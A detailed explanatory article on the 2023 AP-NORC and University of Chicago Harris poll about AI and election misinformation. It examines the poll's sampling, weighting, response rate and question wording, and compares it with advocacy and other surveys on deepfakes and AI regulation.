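# The 2023 AP-NORC and University of Chicago Harris poll on AI and misinformation in the 2024 US election

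## Who ran the poll and how it was taken

The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (the AP-NORC Center) and the University of Chicago Harris School of Public Policy polled 1,017 US adults in October 2023. They published the results on 3 November 2023, a year before the presidential election. In the poll, 58% of respondents expected the use of AI to increase the spread of misinformation in the election. Misinformation here means false or misleading information, whether or not anyone intends it to deceive.

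AI chatbots were still new to the public. OpenAI had released ChatGPT only the previous November, and about three quarters of the people in the poll had never used a chatbot. But campaigns had already started experimenting with AI. The Associated Press's story on the poll, which Euronews ran as *Poll shows most US adults think AI will add to election misinformation*, described the cases so far. In April the Republican National Committee had released an ad made entirely with AI, showing boarded-up shops, armoured patrols in the streets and waves of immigrants as the supposed result of re-electing Joe Biden. Small lettering disclosed that AI had generated it. Ron DeSantis, then running for the Republican nomination, had promoted an ad with AI images of Donald Trump hugging Anthony Fauci, the infectious disease specialist who oversaw the response to COVID-19. Never Back Down, a super PAC (a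 group that can raise and spend unlimited sums independently of a candidate) supporting DeSantis, had cloned Trump's voice to make him seem to narrate a social media post.

The hugging images and the cloned voice were deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that show a person saying or doing something they didn't. The Federal Election Commission was considering a petition to regulate deepfakes in political ads. Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October, a week after interviewing ended, so the order cannot have affected the answers.

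### Sponsors and funding

The Associated Press is a news agency founded in 1846. NORC, originally the National Opinion Research Center, is a nonprofit research institute founded in 1941 with ties to the University of Chicago. The AP-NORC Center's own history, *The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research*, traces the partnership to 2010, when news organisations were cutting their polling budgets and AP and NORC hoped that foundation money could keep up a supply of surveys journalists could use. The Harris School is the university's graduate school of public policy, and it had worked with the Center before on polls about the gig economy and health care. None of the three campaigns for a position on AI in elections, so this was not an advocacy poll.

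The poll's documents name different funders. The AP-NORC Center's *UChicago Harris/AP-NORC Poll* is the topline, the published document with each question's exact wording and overall percentages. Its title page lists NORC as the funder, but its methodology section lists the Harris School. NORC's *There Is Bipartisan Concern About the Use of AI* (2024), the codebook for the poll's data, also lists the Harris School, so the school was probably the funder. The discrepancy matters little because staff from the school and the Center worked together on every part of the study.

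### From the panel to 1,017 interviews

The respondents came from AmeriSpeak, NORC's standing survey panel. The panel is probability-based, meaning that NORC recruits its members by selecting households at random, with each household having a known chance of selection. The alternative is an opt-in panel, where people sign up themselves, usually online, and the pollster weights their answers so that the sample resembles the population.

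According to NORC's *Technical Overview of the AmeriSpeak Panel* (2025), most of the panel's households come from a national sample of addresses. To build that sample, NORC chose 126 metropolitan areas and counties, then 1,514 small segments within them. NORC first contacts households by mail and, where it can, by phone, and about 6% join. It then picks roughly one in five of the rest and tries again with a FedEx package, more money and usually a visit from an interviewer. About 28% of those join. The late joiners tend to be more conservative, less interested in the news and less knowledgeable about science, which matters for a poll on AI and election news. A year before the poll, Dennis, Benz and Mulrow (2022), in *Leveraging Probability Panels for Federally Sponsored Statistical Data Collections*, put the panel at more than 50,000 households.

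The AI questions were part of the AmeriSpeak Omnibus, a monthly survey that several clients share. NORC drew panel members at random, invited them by email or phone, and offered $3 for a completed interview. Between 19 and 23 October, 945 people answered on the web and 72 by telephone. All the interviews were in English, so the Hispanic part of the sample (17% after weighting) includes only people who could be interviewed in English. The panel does not cover about 3% of the household population, including people whose only address is a P.O. box and people in some new buildings.

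NORC discarded 51 interviews before weighting because the respondents had skipped at least half the questions, finished in under a third of the median time, or given the same answer to every item in each grid of questions.

Weighting means counting some respondents for more than one person and others for less, so that the sample matches the population on characteristics with known totals. NORC used age, gender, census division (a regional group of states), race/ethnicity and education, with targets from the 2023 Current Population Survey, a government household survey. The counts in the codebook show how much work the weights had to do:

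| Group | Interviews | After weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 29 | 139 (14%) | 205 (20%) |
| High school graduates, no college | 198 (19%) | 295 (29%) |
| Some college | 381 (37%) | 269 (26%) |
| Living in the Midwest | 302 (30%) | 209 (21%) |
| Democrats, including leaners | 485 (48%) | 453 (44%) |
| Republicans, including leaners | 351 (35%) | 373 (37%) |

(A leaner is someone who first claims no party but, when asked, leans toward one. The AP-NORC Center's party totals include them.)

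For all that, the weights moved the headline figure by only about two points, from 60% of the raw interviews to 58%.

The weighting variables did not include party or past vote, so the party rows in the table shifted only as a side effect of the others. This is a real gap because, as Pew Research Center's *Tips for journalists covering polls during election season and beyond* (2024) notes, polls have done worse in elections where Trump was a candidate. The likeliest reasons are that his supporters are a little more reluctant to answer surveys, or that pollsters wrongly assume they won't vote. Party does enter at an earlier stage. As NORC described its procedure in 2025, the panel's underlying weights use commercial data on households' party affiliation to adjust for those that never joined. The results of a question like this one are also fairly insensitive to the sample's party mix. If Democrats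 and Republicans differed by ten points in their answers, moving four points of the sample from one party to the other would change the overall result by 0.4 points.

The margin of sampling error, the range around a result that reflects the chance of having drawn a different sample, is plus or minus 4.1 points at 95% confidence. A simple random sample of the same size would have done better:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,017) ≈ 0.031, or 3.1 points.

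The margin of error is 4.1 points rather than 3.1 because of the design effect, the factor by which weighting and sample design raise the variance above that of a simple random sample of the same size. Variance is proportional to the square of the margin, so the design effect is (4.1 / 3.07)², or about 1.8. Dividing 1,017 by that gives an effective sample size of about 570, which means the poll is about as precise as a simple random sample of that size.

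This design effect is fairly large. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) cites a New York Times/Siena College poll with a design effect of 1.22. The two-stage recruitment is probably part of the reason, since each household that joined at the second attempt also represents several that NORC did not try again, and so starts with a weight about five times larger. The margins of error are wider for subgroups, at about 6 points for Democrats and 7 for Republicans if the design effect is the same.

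### What a 2.8% response rate implies

The cumulative response rate multiplies the losses at each stage. The recruitment rate was 21.5%, the retention rate (households that had joined and were still active) was 78.9%, and the completion rate among the panel members invited to this survey was 16.4%:

21.5% × 78.9% × 16.4% = 2.8%.

So out of every 1,000 households that NORC originally approached, about 215 joined, 170 were still there, and 28 would have produced an interview. (Since 2025 NORC has left retention out of the calculation, to match the rest of the industry. On that basis the figure would be 3.5%.)

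The overall response rate is ordinary for this kind of poll. Pew Research Center (2023) reported 3% for a survey on its own probability-based panel that year, and Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) gives 2% for one in October 2025. But the two panels lose people at different stages. In the 2023 Pew survey, 92% of the sampled panel members answered, so nearly all the loss came earlier. AmeriSpeak recruits and keeps households much better, but five in six of the people invited to this poll did not complete it. NORC's surveys usually get responses from 40% to 70% of the panel members invited. The five-day window and the $3 payment may explain some of the shortfall. Losing people after the invitation is better than losing them earlier, because NORC already knows the age, education and race of panel members who don't respond and can adjust for them. It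 knows far less about households that never joined.

A response rate this low does not by itself make the result wrong. The bias in an average equals the covariance between people's answers and their probability of responding, divided by the average probability of responding. If willingness to take the survey is unrelated to opinions about AI, the covariance is zero and there is no bias at any response rate. If the two are related, the same covariance produces a larger bias when the response rate is lower.

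Jabkowski, Kohler and Kołczyńska (2025), in *Against All Odds*, examined 776 European surveys that began in 1999 or later. They checked the samples against a known value, the share of women among married respondents in two-person households, which should be almost exactly half. Response rates fell by 7 or 8 points per decade, but the deviation from one half did not grow. This is reassuring for surveys in general, but it applies only loosely to the AP-NORC poll, because the typical response rate in those surveys was around 50% or 60%, most of them used face-to-face interviews, and NORC's weights correct the balance of men and women in any case.

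Dominitz and Manski are more critical, and ask what a poll can establish without any assumptions about the people who did not answer. With this poll's numbers, their formula gives a range of 2% to 99% for the true share of people who expect AI to increase misinformation. Nobody believes either extreme, but the calculation shows that the narrow published range depends on assuming that nonrespondents resemble respondents. If the two groups differ by at most ten points in either direction, the range is 48% to 68%, about twice as wide as the published margin suggests, even before adding sampling error. There would be no majority if nonrespondents were about eight points less likely than respondents to expect an increase.

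The 58% could be off by that much, and the true share is more likely to be lower than higher. People more familiar with AI were more likely to expect an increase, and people with little interest in the news are harder to recruit. Election polls can be checked against the votes. The American Association for Public Opinion Research's review, *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (2025), judged 2024 a good year for public polls after larger-than-typical errors in 2016 and 2020, which suggests that polls can be accurate even with very low response rates. The 58% cannot be checked this way because there is no official count of what Americans expected from AI.

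### The wording and order of the key question

The AP-NORC Center asked whether AI use in the 2024 presidential election would "do more to increase or decrease the spread of false or misleading information", or make little difference. Respondents could answer that it would increase the spread a lot, increase it a little, make not much difference, decrease it a little, or decrease it a lot. Half of them got the options in reverse order, which guards against a tendency to pick the first option.

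This is a decent question. It names both directions, so it gives little room for acquiescence, the tendency of some respondents to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads them. It also has a neutral option, an offered middle answer, in "not much difference". (The poll's later questions about bans and labels had one too, "neither favor nor oppose".)

The question measures only the direction of change people expect in the spread of false information. It does not measure how worried they are, since someone could expect a small increase without worrying about it, or whether they think AI will change who wins. The AP-NORC Center's write-up, *There Is Bipartisan Concern About the Use of AI* (2023), blurs this distinction by reporting that 58% of adults "are concerned about" AI increasing the spread of false information. The joint press release, *There is bipartisan concern about the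 use of artificial intelligence* (2023), also uses "concern" in its headline but describes the 58% more accurately, as people who believe that AI will increase the spread.

The order of the questions may also have affected the answers. Just before this question, respondents were asked how confident they were that information from chatbots "is reliable and factual", and most had little or no confidence. Someone who has just called chatbots unreliable might be more likely to predict that AI will spread falsehoods. The effect could be zero or several points, but NORC did not reverse the two questions for half the sample, so there is no way to tell. The omnibus also included other clients' questions, and the topline does not show what they were or where they appeared.

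The data file is public, and NORC's May 2024 codebook for it covers the individual answers and the weights. Anyone can therefore recalculate the percentages or check how closely distrust of chatbots correlated with expecting more misinformation.

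## What the poll found, overall and by party

The 58% combines about 31% of adults who expected AI to increase the spread of misinformation a lot and 26% who expected it to do so a little. (The rounded figures add up to 57%, but the unrounded figures in NORC's codebook, 31.43% and 26.39%, add up to 57.8%.) Another 34% thought AI wouldn't make much difference, 6% expected a decrease, and 2% didn't know or skipped the question.

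Among people who expected AI to change the amount of misinformation, almost ten times as many expected more as expected less. Those expecting more made up 58% of adults, which is still a majority after allowing for sampling error (about 54% to 62%). But only 31% of adults expected a large increase, and slightly more than a third expected roughly no change. The margin of error on the difference between those two shares is nearly 7 points, so the poll can't show which group was larger. The Center's word "concerned" probably describes the 31% better than the full 58%.

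### Familiarity with AI

Most adults were making predictions about a technology they knew little about. Only 46% had heard or read at least some information about AI chatbots or tools, and 22% had heard nothing. About 26% had used a chatbot and 13% an image generator. Since 30% had used at least one, roughly 9% had used both.

According to the AP-NORC Center's press release, 66% of people who were more familiar with AI tools expected an increase in misinformation, compared with 51% of those who were less familiar. The release doesn't define "more familiar". The Hill's *Majority of Americans think AI will increase 2024 election misinformation* gives 61% for people who had heard a lot or some about AI.

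The overall result helps to sort this out. If "more familiar" means having heard at least some, the two groups make up 46% and 54% of adults, and together they should give the headline figure:

0.46 × 66 + 0.54 × 51 = 57.9

They do. If "more familiar" instead meant having used an AI tool, the same sum would be 0.30 × 66 + 0.70 × 51 = 55.5, and that difference is too large to be due to rounding.

The Hill's 61% is possible, but it would mean that 55% of the less familiar group expected an increase. The gap would be 6 points instead of 15, which is within its margin of error of about 8 points, so there would be no clear evidence that familiarity made a difference. The release's figures are more believable because they come from the pollster and fit the total. The 61% may be a copying error, since 61% is also the share of adults who distrusted chatbots. The data file would show which figure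 is correct.

Even if the 15-point gap is real, it doesn't show that learning about AI makes people more pessimistic. People who had heard about AI probably followed the news more closely, and by late 2023 the news included many warnings about AI and the election. About half of those who had heard little or nothing also expected an increase, so their answers probably reflected a general view of politics or the internet. Rosa Rangel, a Texas Democrat whom the AP interviewed for the story in Euronews, reasoned this way: "Look what happened in 2020 — and that was just social media."

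### Trust in chatbots

Few people planned to use chatbots to follow the election. Only 5% were extremely or very likely to get election information from one, compared with 46% for the news media, 29% for friends and family, and 25% for social media. Including those who were "somewhat likely" brings the chatbot figure to 14%. Younger adults had heard more about AI and used it more, but they were no more likely than older adults to plan to use it for election information.

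About 61% of adults were not very or not at all confident that information from chatbots is reliable and factual, 33% were somewhat confident, and 5% were extremely or very confident. Only 26% had ever used a chatbot, so even if all of them distrusted chatbots, more than half of the people who distrusted chatbots had no experience of using one.

### Which uses of AI people objected to

The AP-NORC Center asked whether each of eight uses of AI in the election would be a good thing, a bad thing, or neither:

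| Use of AI | Good | Neither | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates creating false or misleading images or videos for ads | 3% | 14% | 83% |
| Voters using chatbots to decide whom to vote for | 8% | 24% | 67% |
| Candidates editing or touching up photos or videos for ads | 6% | 27% | 66% |
| Candidates tailoring ads to individual voters | 7% | 29% | 62% |
| Candidates using chatbots to answer voters' questions | 17% | 25% | 56% |
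| Voters using chatbots to learn about a candidate or ballot issue | 12% | 34% | 53% |
| Voters using chatbots to learn how to cast their ballot | 26% | 31% | 43% |
| Voters using chatbots to learn how to register | 37% | 32% | 30% |

The 83% is the most striking number in the table, but it is weak evidence of what people think about AI. The question called the images "false or misleading", so respondents were mostly judging whether candidates should deceive people. Most would presumably also object to a misleading image made in Photoshop, though the poll had no question about that.

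The results for retouching and tailoring are more informative, because campaigns did both long before generative AI and neither question mentioned deception. More than 60% of adults still called each one bad. This suggests that people disliked the use of AI itself, although some may have taken "edit" to mean doctoring a photo, and others may dislike targeted ads of any kind.

People were most comfortable with voters asking chatbots for practical information. More adults thought it good than bad to use a chatbot to find out how to register, although the 7-point difference is about the same as its margin of error. David Sterrett, a researcher at NORC, said in the press release that the public was very skeptical about "any positive impacts" from AI in the election. Given the answers on registration, he slightly overstated the public's skepticism.

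Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, then interim dean of the Harris School, pointed out that AI researchers also worry most about this kind of question, because a chatbot might make up an answer. A voter who gets the registration deadline wrong may not be able to vote, while a slight mistake about a candidate's tax policy wouldn't prevent that. Respondents may have been thinking about how neutral the information is, rather than how harmful a mistake would be. That wouldn't explain why approval was 11 points lower for asking a chatbot how to cast a ballot, which is just as neutral.

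### Responsibility and proposed rules

Large majorities thought that four institutions had at least some responsibility for preventing AI-generated misinformation in the election: technology companies that create AI tools (83%), social media companies (82%), the news media (80%) and the federal government (80%). The Center asked about each one separately, so respondents could assign responsibility to all four. More respondents gave "a lot" of responsibility to the companies that make AI tools (about 63%) than to any of the other three (49% to 53%). The list left out candidates and their campaigns, who had produced the best-known examples of such misinformation so far.

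The poll then asked about eight possible rules:

| Proposal | Favor | Strongly favor | Neither | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal ban on AI content with false or misleading images in political ads | 66% | 55% | 23% | 10% |
| Technology companies label all AI content made on their platforms | 65% | 46% | 21% | 12% |
| Politicians and their supporting groups pledge not to use AI content | 62% | 41% | 28% | 8% |
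| Social media platforms ban AI content with false or misleading images | 60% | 43% | 23% | 17% |
| Social media platforms label all AI content | 58% | 39% | 24% | 18% |
| News outlets label all use of AI in articles and videos | 56% | 37% | 23% | 20% |
| Federal ban on all AI content in political ads | 54% | 34% | 30% | 15% |
| News outlets ban the use of AI in articles and videos | 51% | 32% | 30% | 18% |

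All eight got more than 50%, but for the last two the margin of error extends below half. Opposition never went above 20%.

One of the two federal bans covers all AI content, and the other covers only AI images that are false or misleading. The narrower ban had more support (66% versus 54%) and more strong support (55% versus 34%), so deception mattered a lot to people. It is still surprising that 54% supported the broader ban, which would cover even an ad that used AI to draw a harmless background.

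Powers Gardner and Cleland (2026) argue in *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology* that AI is too hard to define for a law banning AI-generated content. A narrow definition would let someone tell the same lie with a different tool, and a broad one might make ordinary photo editing illegal. The poll didn't define "AI generated content", so respondents who favored the same ban may have had quite different bans in mind.

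This support was probably not firm. Between 21% and 30% of respondents chose the neutral option on each proposal, more than half of the sample had heard little or nothing about AI tools, and the questions didn't mention free speech, enforcement or any other possible drawback. The poll is good evidence that most people liked the idea of rules in 2023, but much weaker evidence that they would have kept supporting a particular bill once opponents ran ads against it.

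### Differences between the parties

The Center described the results as bipartisan. It reported that fewer than one in ten people in either party approved of voters letting chatbots choose their candidate, or of candidates using AI to tailor ads or retouch photos. Exact figures for Democrats and Republicans are available for only three questions. The AP reported the figures on false images and on chatbots answering voters' questions, and The Hill reported those on the federal ban.

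After allowing for the design effect, the poll's 485 Democrats and 351 Republicans are worth about as much as simple random samples of 272 and 197. For the federal ban, the margin on the gap between the parties is therefore

1.96 × √(0.78 × 0.22 / 272 + 0.66 × 0.34 / 197) ≈ 0.082, or about 8 points.

The same calculation for the other two questions gives 6 and 9 points:

| View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | Margin on the gap |
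|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates creating false images is bad | 90% | 85% | 5 | 6 |
| Candidates using chatbots to answer voters is bad | 63% | 56% | 7 | 9 |
| Favor a federal ban on misleading AI images in ads | 78% | 66% | 12 | 8 |

The gap between the parties is larger than the margin of error only on the ban. Democrats were more willing to have the federal government step in, but two thirds of Republicans agreed, which is a lot of support for a new federal restriction. On the other two questions, the parties may not have differed at all. The AP also reported that a somewhat larger share of Democrats than of Republicans gave social media companies "a lot" of responsibility, without giving the size of the gap.

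The people who leaned toward neither party, about 19% of adults, seem to have been the real outliers. No published figure shows how they answered, but it is possible to infer one. Overall support for the ban was 66.2%. Democrats were 44.5% of the weighted sample, Republicans 36.7%, and people leaning to neither party 18.8%, so support among this last group must have been about

(66.2 − 0.445 × 78 − 0.367 × 66) / 0.188 ≈ 39%.

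The 39% figure is an estimate from rounded figures, and rounding could move it by about two points in either direction. Sampling error adds about ten more, because the group had only about 180 interviews. Still, the estimate is 27 points below the Republican figure, a far larger gap than chance would produce.

The estimate relies on The Hill's party figures, and The Hill's 61% for familiarity is doubtful. But the AP's figures produce the same pattern. They imply that about 61% of people leaning to neither party thought false images were bad and about 42% thought the same of chatbots answering voters, both well below the figures for either party.

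Many people outside the parties probably chose the neutral option, rather than favoring AI in campaigns, since only 10% of all adults opposed the ban and some of those were surely Democrats or Republicans. People who avoid both parties often care less about politics, which could explain their weaker views on how campaigns should behave. "Bipartisan" fairly describes the support for the ban, though support was not equally high among everyone.

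The topline, the press release, the Center's online summary, and the AP's and The Hill's stories do not break down the 58% by party. In the release, "bipartisan" describes views on the uses of AI and on the rules, not the prediction about misinformation. The poll's headline therefore does not prove that Democrats and Republicans were equally likely to expect an increase. They may have been, and the data file could be used to check because it contains both variables.

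### What became of the proposed rules

The federal government did not adopt the ban that two thirds of adults favored. In September 2024 the Federal Election Commission voted not to write new rules for AI in campaign ads, saying that the existing law against fraudulent misrepresentation already applied to AI, according to its *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024). Two years later there were still no federal rules specific to AI in elections, according to Shapanka's *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms*. By June 2026, however, 31 states had laws on election deepfakes, the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026) reported. Twenty-eight of these laws require disclosure, which the poll hadn't asked about for political ads, while Maryland, Minnesota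 and Texas prohibit some deepfakes even with a label. Enforcement has been rare, and Governing's *Concerns About AI Election Impacts Are Overblown (So Far)* found no documented case in 2024. Courts have also started to block the laws. A federal court suspended California's law against undisclosed deepfakes of candidates weeks before the 2024 election, the Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024) reported, and Mendez (2025), in *Kohls v. Bonta*, later ruled against it without a trial. The same judge struck down a companion law requiring platforms to remove such deepfakes, and California's appeal was before the Ninth Circuit in 2026, according to HLLI's *Kohls v. Bonta*, a page by lawyers for the plaintiffs. In September 2026 a federal judge also found Montana's requirement for disclaimers on negative AI ads likely unconstitutional, according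 to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026), but the order protects only the former legislator and the political committee that sued.

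## How the results compare with advocacy polls and other surveys

Groups that campaign for rules on AI ran polls in the months after the AP-NORC survey and usually found higher levels of concern and support for action. Between 80% and 87% of their respondents were concerned about AI fakes or wanted something done about them. In the AP-NORC poll, 58% expected more misinformation and 66% favored a ban on misleading AI images in political ads.

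An advocacy poll is one that a group commissions or runs while campaigning on the issue the poll covers. Such a poll can be accurate, but the group chooses the questions and the headline number, and it can withhold a disappointing result. In AI Impacts' list of polls, *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022, last updated January 2024), Zach Stein-Perlman warns that whether the progressive polling firm Data for Progress releases a survey "may depend on its results".

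The AP-NORC poll is a useful check on the other surveys because AP-NORC had no AI policy to promote and published the full wording and results of its AI questions, but nobody seems to have used it that way. Stein-Perlman's list omits the poll, and Yan, Morrow and colleagues (2025) cite it in *The origin of public concerns over AI supercharging misinformation* without comparing their figures with it. The comparisons below are therefore original and use only published percentages.

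### Were the sponsors neutral?

Calling the AP "neutral" is a little too strong, because it reports on AI companies and also does business with one. *ChatGPT creator OpenAI signs deal with AP to license news stories* (O'Brien, 2023) reported that in July 2023, three months before the poll's interviews, the AP agreed to license part of its text archive to OpenAI in return for access to OpenAI's technology and expertise. The two organisations did not disclose the price. The AP also competes with chatbots for people who want election news, and the poll asked how far people trusted chatbots. The OpenAI deal might lead the AP to be less critical of AI, while competition with chatbots might lead it to publicise distrust of them. There is no sign that either interest affected the questions.

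The poll's sponsors were independent of the campaigns for and against AI rules, which is enough for its results to serve as a check on advocacy polls. The AP-NORC Center does consider misinformation harmful. Benz (2024), the Center's director, wrote in *Public Understanding of Misinformation* that good polling can help prevent its spread, and the Center had also run a poll on the subject with Robert F. Kennedy Human Rights, an advocacy group. But holding that view is very different from campaigning for a federal ban on deepfakes.

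### Issue One and the federal ban

The closest match to an AP-NORC question comes from Issue One, a group that campaigns for changes to election and social media law. In November 2023, it placed three questions on a monthly Citizen Data survey of 1,004 registered voters. For one, respondents said how far they agreed or disagreed that "federal action is needed to curb" fake AI images and videos in elections and campaigns. A month earlier, AP-NORC had asked whether people would favor, oppose, or neither favor nor oppose a federal ban on AI content with false or misleading images in political ads.

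| Answer | Issue One | AP-NORC |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree / strongly favor | 57% | 55% |
| Somewhat agree / somewhat favor | 29% | 11% |
| Neither | not offered | 23% |
| Somewhat disagree / somewhat oppose | 4% | 5% |
| Strongly disagree / strongly oppose | 4% | 5% |
| Not sure, or skipped | 5% | 1% |

Total support was 87% in one poll and 66% in the other. Strong support differed by only 2 points, which is well within sampling error. The rest of the gap, about 18 points, comes from people who answered "somewhat".

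The neutral option probably explains much of the gap between the AP-NORC and Issue One results. If AP-NORC hadn't offered it, and the 23% who chose it had split like everyone else, about 87% in favor and 13% against, support would have risen by 20 points to 86%, almost exactly Issue One's figure. That assumption is generous, because people who pick a middle answer tend to have weaker views and might have split more evenly.

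Acquiescence could explain the difference. Issue One presented a statement in favor of federal action and no statement against it. Someone with no firm opinion who wants to be agreeable will tend to say "somewhat agree". The other two questions had the same form, and 86% agreed that social media companies have a responsibility to limit false election information, while 76% agreed that the federal government should regularly fund state election administration. That 76% is high for a subject as dry as election funding, but without a balanced version of the question, nobody can tell how much of it was acquiescence.

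The polls also differed in whom they interviewed. Registered voters are more likely to favor a party, and support for the ban in the AP-NORC poll was much lower among people who lean toward neither party. Excluding those people raises AP-NORC's figure from 66% to about 73%, so the difference in population might explain up to a third of the gap. "Action" is also a milder word than "ban". Someone who wants labels on AI images but no prohibition could agree in the Issue One poll and choose "neither" in the AP-NORC poll.

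These explanations overlap, and the published figures aren't enough to separate them. But a different population or a milder proposal should also have raised strong support, which was nearly the same in both polls, at 55% to 57%. This suggests that the answer options were the main cause. It also makes strong support the most dependable result in either poll.

A later survey found less support for a ban than AP-NORC did. In September 2024, YouGov (2024) asked 3,338 adults about banning people or groups from knowingly sharing deceptive AI-generated election material in the months around an election, and 57% supported it. Support may have been lower because this ban would apply to ordinary people as well as campaigns. YouGov's lower figure also shows that opt-in panels like the one it uses don't always produce higher numbers.

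### Other advocates, for and against regulation

In February 2024, Data for Progress and Accountable Tech, a group that campaigns for tighter regulation of technology companies, polled 1,225 likely voters. Fairclough and Blank reported in *Voters Overwhelmingly Believe in Regulating Deepfakes and the Use of Artificial Intelligence* that 80% were concerned about deepfakes of candidates and political figures in the November election. Seven Letter's *Artificial Intelligence Public Polling* (2024) gives the full breakdown as 47% very concerned, 33% somewhat, 15% only a little and 5% not at all.

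Respondents first read that deepfakes use AI to create "convincing" images, audio and video of things people never said or did. This definition is accurate, but it also describes the danger, and people answered the question right after reading it. The news had also changed since October, because in January someone had used an AI clone of Biden's voice in calls telling New Hampshire voters to stay home from the primary.

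The 80% is also about worry, while AP-NORC's 58% is a prediction, and someone can worry about deepfakes without expecting more misinformation overall.

The AI Policy Institute's *Poll*, a press release about a survey of 1,103 voters on 12 February 2024, shows how much the answers can vary within one survey. It gives four figures on whether AI companies should be liable for deceptive content:

- 84% said companies whose models people use to make fake political content should be liable.
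- 75% supported liability for developers when people use AI content for scams and deceptive political tactics.
- 70% supported legislation to make companies liable for political deepfakes.
- 66% supported holding ElevenLabs, the voice-cloning company, liable for the New Hampshire calls.

Support was highest for the general principle. It was 14 points lower when the question mentioned legislation and 18 points lower when it named a company. The release's opening paragraph gives support for holding ElevenLabs liable as "more than 80%", but the figure further down is 66%. The writer apparently used the figure for companies in general. This discrepancy shows why Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, advise readers of AI polls to check the detailed results instead of relying on the presenter's summary.

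The institute's release openly describes its core mission as being "to demonstrate that the general public has valid concerns" about AI and wants regulation, and it talks of using polls to "pressure lawmakers to take action". Because the institute had decided in advance what its polls should demonstrate, it had an obvious reason to prefer the 84% to the 66%, though to its credit it published both.

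Advocates on the other side have the same incentive. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), which campaigns for free speech, commissioned Morning Consult to interview 2,005 registered voters in May 2025. The headline of FIRE's *Voters strongly support prioritizing freedom of speech in potential AI regulation* (2025) is based mainly on a question about which of two priorities should come first. Protecting free speech was chosen by 47% and stopping deceptive content by 37%, and "strongly" overstates that 10-point lead. In the same poll, 60% thought that sharing AI-generated content harmed the electoral process more than government regulation of it did.

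FIRE also found that 81% were concerned that officials would abuse rules on AI election content to suppress criticism, almost the same as the 80% concerned about deepfakes in the Data for Progress poll. People can worry about both, so this level of concern is evidently a poor guide to which policy they would choose.

In the AP-NORC poll, 66% thought it bad for candidates to edit or touch up photos or videos with AI. FIRE asked about using any digital software, including AI, to make a candidate's wrinkles or blemishes less visible, and 39% found this unacceptable while 29% found it acceptable. FIRE's example is more harmless than AP-NORC's "edit or touch-up", but the difference could also mean that many of AP-NORC's respondents objected more to AI than to retouching.

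### Sponsor or wording?

Many surveys by people with nothing to promote find concern at least as high as the advocacy polls do, which suggests that advocacy is not the main reason for the high numbers. For example, Yan and colleagues surveyed 1,000 adults in August 2023 with funding from Northeastern University and found that 83.4% were concerned that AI "could be used to spread misinformation" in the election, slightly above the Data for Progress figure. They suggest that sensationalised news coverage contributed to the concern, and they call for more balanced reporting.

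The format of their question made a high share of concerned answers likely. The options were "very concerned" (44.6%), "somewhat concerned" (38.8%), "not concerned at all" (9.5%) and "don't know/not sure" (7.1%). Respondents had no neutral option and nothing between "somewhat" and "not at all", so anyone with a slight worry had to count as concerned. The question was also about what AI *could* do, and it is hard to argue that nobody could use AI to spread misinformation.

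The sample came from an opt-in panel run by the firm Dynata, and only 15% of the sample had a college degree, compared with 28% of adults in the census. But concern did not differ significantly by education, so this gap probably had little effect on the result. Non-probability samples like this one are normal in AI surveys. Of 112 such surveys in a database that Dreksler and colleagues used, only 18% had probability samples.

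Elon University's poll of 1,020 adults in April 2024 gives the clearest evidence that question wording affects the results. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *More than three-fourths of Americans fear abuses of artificial intelligence* (2024) reports that 78% thought AI abuse was at least somewhat likely to affect the outcome of the presidential election. The center asked about three kinds of abuse and counted everyone who thought any one of them likely. The individual figures were 73% for manipulating social media, 70% for generating fake information, and 62% for persuading people not to vote. But when the center asked the same people whether AI would help or hurt the election process, only 39% said it would hurt, while 5% said it would help, 17% expected not much impact, and 37% weren't sure.

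That is a difference of 39 points within one university's poll. It also seems odd that more people expected AI abuse to affect who won than expected AI to harm the process. This is probably because the second question gave people an easy way to say that they didn't know or didn't expect much to change. AP-NORC's question also had such an option, and 34% chose "not much difference".

The AP-NORC Center's own results also varied with the question asked. ABC News' *Most Americans don't trust AI-powered election information* (2024) reported that the center and USAFacts, a nonprofit that publishes government data, polled 1,019 adults from the same panel in July and August 2024. In that poll, 64% distrusted information from chatbots, about the same as the 61% a year earlier. But only 43% said AI would make it harder to find factual information about the election, according to The Hill.

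| Poll | Question | Share | Sponsor campaigns on AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, August 2023 (listed by AI Impacts) | Concerned about misleading deepfakes | 85% | No |
| Yan and colleagues, August 2023 | Concerned that AI could spread election misinformation | 83% | No |
| Fairclough and Blank, February 2024 | Concerned about deepfakes of political figures in the election | 80% | Yes |
| Imagining the Digital Future Center, April 2024 | AI abuse likely to affect the outcome | 78% | No |
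| AP-NORC Center, October 2023 | AI will increase election misinformation | 58% | No |
| AP-NORC and USAFacts, summer 2024 | AI will make factual election information harder to find | 43% | No |
| Imagining the Digital Future Center, April 2024 | AI will hurt the election process | 39% | No |

Concern also looks lower when only the stronger answers are counted. Pew Research Center reported in September 2024 that 57% of adults were extremely or very concerned about people using AI to spread fake or misleading information about the candidates and campaigns.

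Wording therefore matters more than sponsorship in itself, but sponsors choose the wording. The table has only one poll from an advocate for regulation, so its absence from the lower half could be chance. Advocates may instead prefer questions that produce high numbers, or may not publish low ones. To settle this, sponsors on both sides would have to ask the same questions and commit to publishing the results, whatever they were.

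Party made little difference in most of these polls. Eli Yokley of Morning Consult told Axios (2023) that concern about AI-driven misinformation was a "political uniter". In the Data for Progress poll, Democrats, independents and Republicans were within three points of one another. Elon found no notable party gap in the 78%, although Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say AI would hurt the process (49% to 38%). AP-NORC's 58% was therefore probably similar in both parties too.

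### Familiarity and television news

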